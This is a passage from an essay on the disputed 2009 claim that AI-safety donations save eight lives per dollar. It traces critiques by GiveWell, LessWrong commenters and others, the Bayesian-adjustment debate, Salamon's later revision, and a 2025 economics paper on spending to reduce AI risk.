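Most of the doubt concerns the 1%. The opening talk gave arguments that AI is possible and that it would be dangerous, but very little reason to think that work done in 2009 has a 30% chance, rather than 3% or 0.03%, of being decisive for a machine of unknown design at an unknown date. The soft takeoff case probably matters for the same reason. If AI arrives gradually, many more people will work on its safety once the danger is visible, so the work a few researchers did decades earlier is less likely to decide the outcome.

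Commenters on the LessWrong post disagreed about whether such numbers are worth anything. One called statements like the 80% chance that AI kills us "entirely devoid of content", and argued that even a superficial comparison with similar cases is more closely tied to reality than a made-up figure. Another thought the right comparison was with expert consensus. The first commenter goes too far, since anyone who rejects Salamon's conclusion can use her four numbers to say which step they reject. But the commenter is right that multiplying guesses adds no evidence, and the result can be no more reliable than the weakest guess.

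Another commenter had built a calculator with Salamon's numbers as its defaults, and found that almost any research on existential risk gave huge returns, though successful AI would also solve the other risks. The returns are huge mainly because the calculation counts all 7 billion people alive, as it would for any threat to everyone. For example, to show that a donor should prefer AI safety to research on engineered plagues, Salamon would need a similar calculation for the plague research.

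### The next dollar

Even if all the inputs are right, eight lives per dollar is an average, which spreads the whole benefit evenly over all the effort. A person in the audience with $100 to give needs to know the marginal value of that $100, which is how much benefit it adds to what other people's spending will achieve anyway.

The last dollar can do less or more good than the average dollar. People usually do the most useful things first, so later money tends to do less. For example, if the chance of success grew with the square root of total spending, the last dollar would save four lives, half the average. But some projects achieve little until they reach a certain size. *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* is about how many AI researchers a dollar can persuade to take safety seriously. Blog posts had already convinced the people who were easiest to persuade, and the hardest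 would need years of friendship with someone who cared about the subject. Many of the rest might be persuaded if journals published many good safety papers by many different authors, but no organisation had the staff or money to produce that many. One paper would do little, but a whole literature might change the field. If so, the next million dollars could do more than the last million did.

The same difficulty affects more careful estimates. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, which values such work by its benefits to people rather than by the extra people it brings into existence, warns that the result depends heavily on how much risk additional effort is assumed to remove. It also suggests that when people's results differ by a factor of ten because of such inputs, most of the disagreement is about facts rather than the ethics of future people. That seems right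 for Salamon's calculation too, since she had already left out most future people.

By her estimate, each dollar would save eight expected lives out of 7 billion, which means lowering the chance of extinction by about one in 900 million. An organisation that spent $500,000 a year at that rate would lower it by about one in 1,750 each year. Whether a particular group of researchers is doing that well depends on the group and its plans, and can't be inferred from the probability that AI is dangerous.

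### Work that does harm

Salamon's four inputs leave out the chance that current work makes things worse, for example by helping someone else build a powerful AI without the safeguards. That chance has to be subtracted from the 7.68%. If current work has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened, the net figure is 5.68% and a dollar saves about six lives. If the chance is above 7.68%, the average dollar causes more deaths than it prevents.

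The LessWrong reader worried that money for the institute might do slight harm on balance. The post gives a 20% chance that intelligence is conceptually clean, so that researchers can prove things about an AI's behaviour, and a 60% chance that it is messy, so that AI develops slowly and partly by experiment. For the clean world the reader kept Salamon's numbers, which give 7%, and 7% of 20% is 1.4%. For the messy world the reader lowered three inputs, to 70% for building AI, 30% for managing safeguards and 20% for current work, which gives roughly 3%, and 3% of 60% is 1.8%. On these estimates, the two worlds deserve about equal attention. But the reader thought that the institute was working only on the clean sort. The harm could come if it also discouraged research on the messy sort, because people would then be less prepared for the world the reader considered more likely.

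A commenter replied that most academic research was already on messy AI, so extra work on clean AI probably did more good. The reader answered that hardly anyone was trying to make messy AI *safe*, and that most of the field was "charging forward recklessly".

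## The dispute over eight lives per dollar

The first reaction came while Salamon was still on stage. The blogger for The New Atlantis wrote that estimates like hers always have a touch of the absurd, that "here they seem especially silly", and that the talk was a very underwhelming end to the summit. The same post mistakes the 7% for the risk of doom, so it doesn't test the estimate well.

*Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, by a LessWrong reader, tried to use the numbers to make a decision. Without rounding, its 1.4% for clean AI and 1.8% for messy AI become 1.5% and 2.0%, which doesn't change the conclusion. When commenters criticized the inputs, the reader replied that they could all be a lot smaller without affecting the point about interference between the two kinds of work. The reader's only sincere estimate was that "we are probably screwed", and the figure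 that mattered for a decision was how much difference one's own actions could make on the margin. Most of the later dispute was about that figure, though the participants didn't always realize it.

### GiveWell declines to recommend the institute

Donors had been asking GiveWell, the charity evaluator, what it thought of the Singularity Institute. GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky answered on its blog in June 2010. He believed AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and thought it a shame that many people laughed off the subject. But he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for a donor to do good. He planned to attend that summer's summit to learn more.

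In the comments he complained that the arguments he kept hearing for giving money to prevent extinction would sound equally good whatever the facts were, whoever was doing the work and whatever they proposed to do. Salamon's calculation is open to this complaint, because her first three inputs would stay the same even if the institute replaced all its staff and plans.

Karnofsky also worried about what Yudkowsky had named "Pascal's Mugging", in which a stranger offers to do some astronomically large good in exchange for the contents of your wallet. However unlikely you think he is to deliver, he can promise a good so large that its expected value exceeds what you would hand over. Karnofsky was willing to act on small probabilities, and said he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figures. He objected to paying when he had no sense of the probability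 beyond "very unlikely", because he didn't think his mind was precise enough to assign a number as low as the case might warrant.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead replied that reducing extinction risk is more like voting. In some swing states a single vote has about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a US presidential election, yet nobody considers voting a mugging. He found it plausible that a lifetime of effective donations could lower the risk of extinction by one in a billion, and thought this was a large enough reduction to answer the objection.

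That may be true, but it is a far more modest claim than Salamon's, since she estimated that a single dollar does about that much. One billionth of 7 billion people is seven lives. A donor who gives $100,000 over a career would then pay about $14,000 per life, a worse deal than GiveWell's recommended charities seemed to offer, unless future generations also count.

In February 2011, Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray and others at the institute. They said it spent about $500,000 a year and had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel. Salamon earned $36,000 and was working with her colleague Carl Shulman to get the group's ideas into academic journals. When Karnofsky asked whether substantially more money would lead to more work, they said they had no immediate plans for more funding, though a team to build a friendly AI might one day cost several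 million dollars a year.

This makes it hard to apply the figure of eight lives per dollar to a donation. Whatever the average dollar achieved, an extra dollar donated in early 2011 would mostly have gone into savings. It could have done good later only if the institute found the right team. By January 2012, Karnofsky reported, the institute's representatives were saying they could use more money after all, but they did not specify what for.

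Karnofsky accepted many of the institute's premises but was "a pretty long way from sold" on its team and approach. He saw few achievements that outsiders could recognise as impressive, such as patents or commercially viable inventions, and the people best placed to judge the institute's arguments seemed to him to be ignoring them. The staff answered that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had spent several days around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal and had found none. They also feared that publishing useful AI techniques would help someone build an unsafe AI first. This caution may have been sensible, but it left outsiders with little to check. Karnofsky thought the institute could safely sell something harmless, like translation software.

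The two sides did agree about Pascal's Mugging. Karnofsky said he wouldn't endorse the project based on an infinitesimal chance of success, and the staff said they didn't make that argument themselves, though others might make it on their behalf.

### The figure in a fundraiser

That summer, in a LessWrong thread about the institute's fundraiser, a supporter cited eight lives per dollar as the value of donating to it. Jacob Steinhardt, later a machine-learning researcher, replied that such a figure was very improbable before hearing any argument, so it would take a lot of evidence to establish. He also thought it was a bad general policy to believe sketchy arguments with extreme conclusions, unless there was some reason to think this one was different. He said he meant no offence to Salamon and looked forward to reading the paper once it was written.

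One reply restated the figure as a cut in the risk of extinction of about one in a billion per dollar, or 1 in 2,000 for doubling the institute's budget for a year. These numbers are consistent with the $500,000 budget in Karnofsky's notes. The claim is easier to judge in this form. Saving eight lives for a dollar sounds like a scam, while a 1 in 2,000 chance that a small group's work over a year decides whether people survive sounds high but not crazy.

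Steinhardt guessed that even unlimited funding for existential risk research would lower the total risk by only about 1%, and he thought even that could be a gross overestimate, because people are so bad at estimating small probabilities. Someone replied that Steinhardt probably wasn't 97% confident that people have so little control over the future. Salamon's inputs imply that current work alone lowers the risk by about seven percentage points, so anyone who shares Steinhardt's guess has to reject at least one of them.

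*Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* reached a similar result in 2011 with a separate model, which came out of an evening's brainstorming at a rationality camp. The model assumes that there is a 10% risk from AI, that a randomly chosen researcher will make the key breakthrough, and that humanity survives if that researcher takes safety seriously. It also assumes that a hundred good papers, at $100,000 each, would win over 30% of researchers. On these assumptions, $10 million cuts the risk by three percentage points, or 3 in a billion per dollar. The post converts this to "a little over two" lives per dollar, but for 7 billion people the correct figure is 21.

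The post's author was suspicious of such a huge number, but said the work would still be an extraordinary bargain unless the estimate were cut by another factor of a thousand, and couldn't find a reason to cut it that much. Yudkowsky objected that wanting to build a safe AI doesn't give anyone the ability to do it. At most, a newly worried researcher might quit, and then the next researcher would destroy the world a little later. Others pointed out that careless teams are likely to finish before careful ones, so an estimate that picks the winner at random is too optimistic.

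Another commenter said that a couple of participants had drafted the model and that the institute neither advocated it nor taught it at the camp. The commenter estimated a much smaller benefit from persuading 30% of researchers, because avoiding disaster also takes know-how.

The rough agreement between the two models does not support Salamon. Both get their enormous results by multiplying by the same 7 billion, and the other inputs are guesses by people who had been reading each other's work and talking to each other.

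### Pulling high estimates down

Later in 2011 Karnofsky expressed this kind of suspicion mathematically. GiveWell's *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)* treats an estimate of how much good a charity does as a noisy measurement. It combines the estimate with a prior, which describes how much good charities in general do, and gives more weight to whichever is more precise.

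In the simplest version, the prior is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If someone gives you an estimate of *x*, with an error whose standard deviation is *s*, your best guess should be *x*/(1 + *s*²). An estimate of 10 with an error of 1 gives 5. The same estimate with an error of 10 gives about 0.1, so it should barely move your guess from 0.

A second post, GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, considers what happens when larger estimates have proportionally larger errors. If the error is as large as the estimate, the formula becomes *x*/(1 + *x*²), which peaks at 0.5 when *x* is 1 and falls to about 0.1 when *x* is 10. Once *x* exceeds 1, a higher estimate therefore makes the charity look worse. Evidence from several independent directions solves this problem by reducing the error. GiveWell also had a practical reason to distrust such estimates,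 because it had recently checked a leading set of cost-effectiveness figures for aid and found serious faults.

The most thorough reply is *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (Kaas 2013), which MIRI paid for and which uses Salamon's figure. Kaas warns, among other things, against lowering an estimate because it seems too good to be true when the person who made it has already done so.

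Kaas's main objection is that Karnofsky's prior almost entirely determines the conclusion. On a bell curve, a value ten standard deviations above the average is about 10²² times less likely than the average itself, so the model rules out extraordinary charities before any evidence is considered. Shulman had pointed out that vaccination in poor countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving measures in rich ones, a gap that such a prior would have made almost impossible.

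Kaas then treats Salamon's estimate as all-or-nothing, so that AI risk work either saves a life for about ten cents or does nothing. International aid saves one for about $1,000. On those terms, a donor who cares only about people now alive should still prefer to fund AI risk work unless the chance that Salamon is right is below 1 in 10,000.

One of Kaas's own examples suggests that this test is harder to pass than it sounds. The example assumes that every charity saves at least 10 lives per million dollars, and that the share saving more than *X* is inversely proportional to *X* to the power 1.5. One in a thousand then saves over 1,000 lives per million dollars, and one in a million saves over 100,000. Kaas stops there and argues that evidence can overcome one-in-a-million odds. But Salamon's figure is 8 million lives per million dollars, which has a probability of about 1.4 in a billion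 under the same formula. To raise that to 1 in 10,000, the evidence has to favour her estimate by about 70,000 to 1.

Knowing what a charity is trying to do may be enough evidence. Most charities aren't attempting anything on this scale, and one commenter pointed out that even knowing a charity isn't a donkey sanctuary counts as evidence. If only twenty charities in a million are trying to prevent extinction, and all the extraordinarily effective ones are among them, knowing that a charity is one of the twenty favours it by 50,000 to 1. On this prior, Salamon's estimate comes close to break-even with aid, which is much better than Karnofsky's bell curve allows but much worse than eight lives per dollar. The all-or-nothing bet also leaves out the possibility that the work does harm, which Kaas mentions in the conclusion because Karnofsky had argued that this was true of MIRI.

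Karnofsky replied in the comments that he agreed with the title and always had. He said his adjustment was only meant to defeat arguments for a charity that relied on the size of the stakes and made no strong case that it could have an impact. He added that ordinary good works also have indirect effects, including a small chance of enormous ones, so the gap between them and work to prevent extinction is smaller than it looks. By then the two sides mostly agreed about the mathematics but still disagreed about MIRI.

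Another commenter there, almost certainly Yudkowsky because the commenter claims to have invented the term "Pascal's Mugging", went through Salamon's inputs one at a time. Yudkowsky thought 80% was low for the chance that people ever build AI. A 20% chance of surviving AI without safeguards seemed to him "quite an amazing bonanza to get for free". He thought the 30% for current work was arguably too low, because even if MIRI collapsed and somebody else succeeded, MIRI would probably have contributed. He denied that a 7% chance of success was a Pascal's Mugging, since people start internet companies at similar odds.

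A critic answered that, for a donor, the 30% has to be the chance that people live if the institute gets the money and die if it doesn't, not just the chance that the institute has something to do with success. The critic was right, because Yudkowsky's looser reading overstates the benefit. Yudkowsky had a stronger point when he said that in any large effort that either succeeds or fails, each extra dollar has only a tiny chance of being decisive. A tiny chance per dollar is therefore not an objection in itself, but this doesn't show how small the chance is.

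### Kruel's quotation and Salamon's revision

On 22 September 2013 Alexander Kruel, a frequent critic of MIRI, published a post listing figures about the institute. One, which he attributed to Salamon, was "8 lives saved per dollar donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute". She can't have used this wording in 2009, because the institute still had its old name.

Kruel's line about MIRI came up again the following January, in the comments under *Another critique of effective altruism* (Steinhardt, 2014). Steinhardt accused effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and time, of making over-confident claims. His examples were about global poverty, such as the philosopher Peter Singer's claim in 2009 that $200 could save a life. Commenters added GiveWell's old estimate that VillageReach could save a life for under $1,000, and then Kruel's line.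 So the estimates usually compared with Salamon's figure were doubtful too, though nobody suggested that they were wrong by a factor of thousands.

Commenters then argued about whether Kruel had misrepresented Salamon. One objected that the estimate wasn't about donations to MIRI, that she had attached warnings to it, and that she had since retracted it. Another replied that she had put the figure on a slide, had plainly meant it, and had given the talk in public, where anyone could check the context.

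The charge about MIRI is literally correct, since Salamon named no recipient. But she then asked for money for the institute, and its supporters had used the figure in the same way two years before Kruel did. The charge about warnings is half right, because she told people not to trust the calculation but then said the bargain seemed robust. The charge about the retraction fails, because she first gave her revised view in this thread, months after Kruel's post.

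Muehlhauser, who had written the 2012 chapter with Salamon, agreed that Kruel had left out important context. He then quoted her remark about robustness and said he definitely disagreed: "I don't think the estimate is anywhere near that robust." Somebody asked whether this was MIRI's official position, and the answer was that individuals at MIRI hold positions on such questions but MIRI itself does not. The questioner called the original estimate a travesty and said Salamon had made up numbers and multiplied them to get a self-serving result.

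Salamon then commented, agreeing with Muehlhauser. The issue seemed more complicated to her than it had in 2009, her estimate of the impact of donating was "lower (though still high)", and she would no longer call a particular calculation robust. One reader asked for even a rough range, suggesting something like $1 to $50 per life, but got no answer in the thread.

Her revision is compatible with a very wide range of numbers. At $50 a life, the work would be 400 times less cost-effective than she had told the summit, though many donors would still consider its cost-effectiveness high. She did clearly give up the claim that the conclusion would survive almost any reasonable change to the inputs. In 2009, that claim had made the precise figure seem unimportant.

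### Asking how much to spend

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, starts from what people already pay to avoid small risks of death. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, a figure that comes largely from the extra wages people demand for dangerous jobs. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than annual US output per person.

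Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. How much to spend depends on the size of the risk, the value people put on their lives, and how far spending reduces the risk. Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

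For the United States, 1% of GDP is about $300 billion a year. If the country spent that much every year for ten years and this cut its citizens' risk of dying by one percentage point, it would save about 3.4 million expected lives at nearly $900,000 each. That is about seven million times the price Salamon quoted, but still cheap by the standards of American regulators.

Jones avoids some of the problems with Salamon's figure by asking when further spending stops being worthwhile instead of dividing a total benefit by a total cost. But he still needs to estimate how much the spending would reduce the risk, because if it achieves nothing, the right amount to spend is zero, however large the danger. That estimate is nearly as hard to find as Salamon's 30% was.
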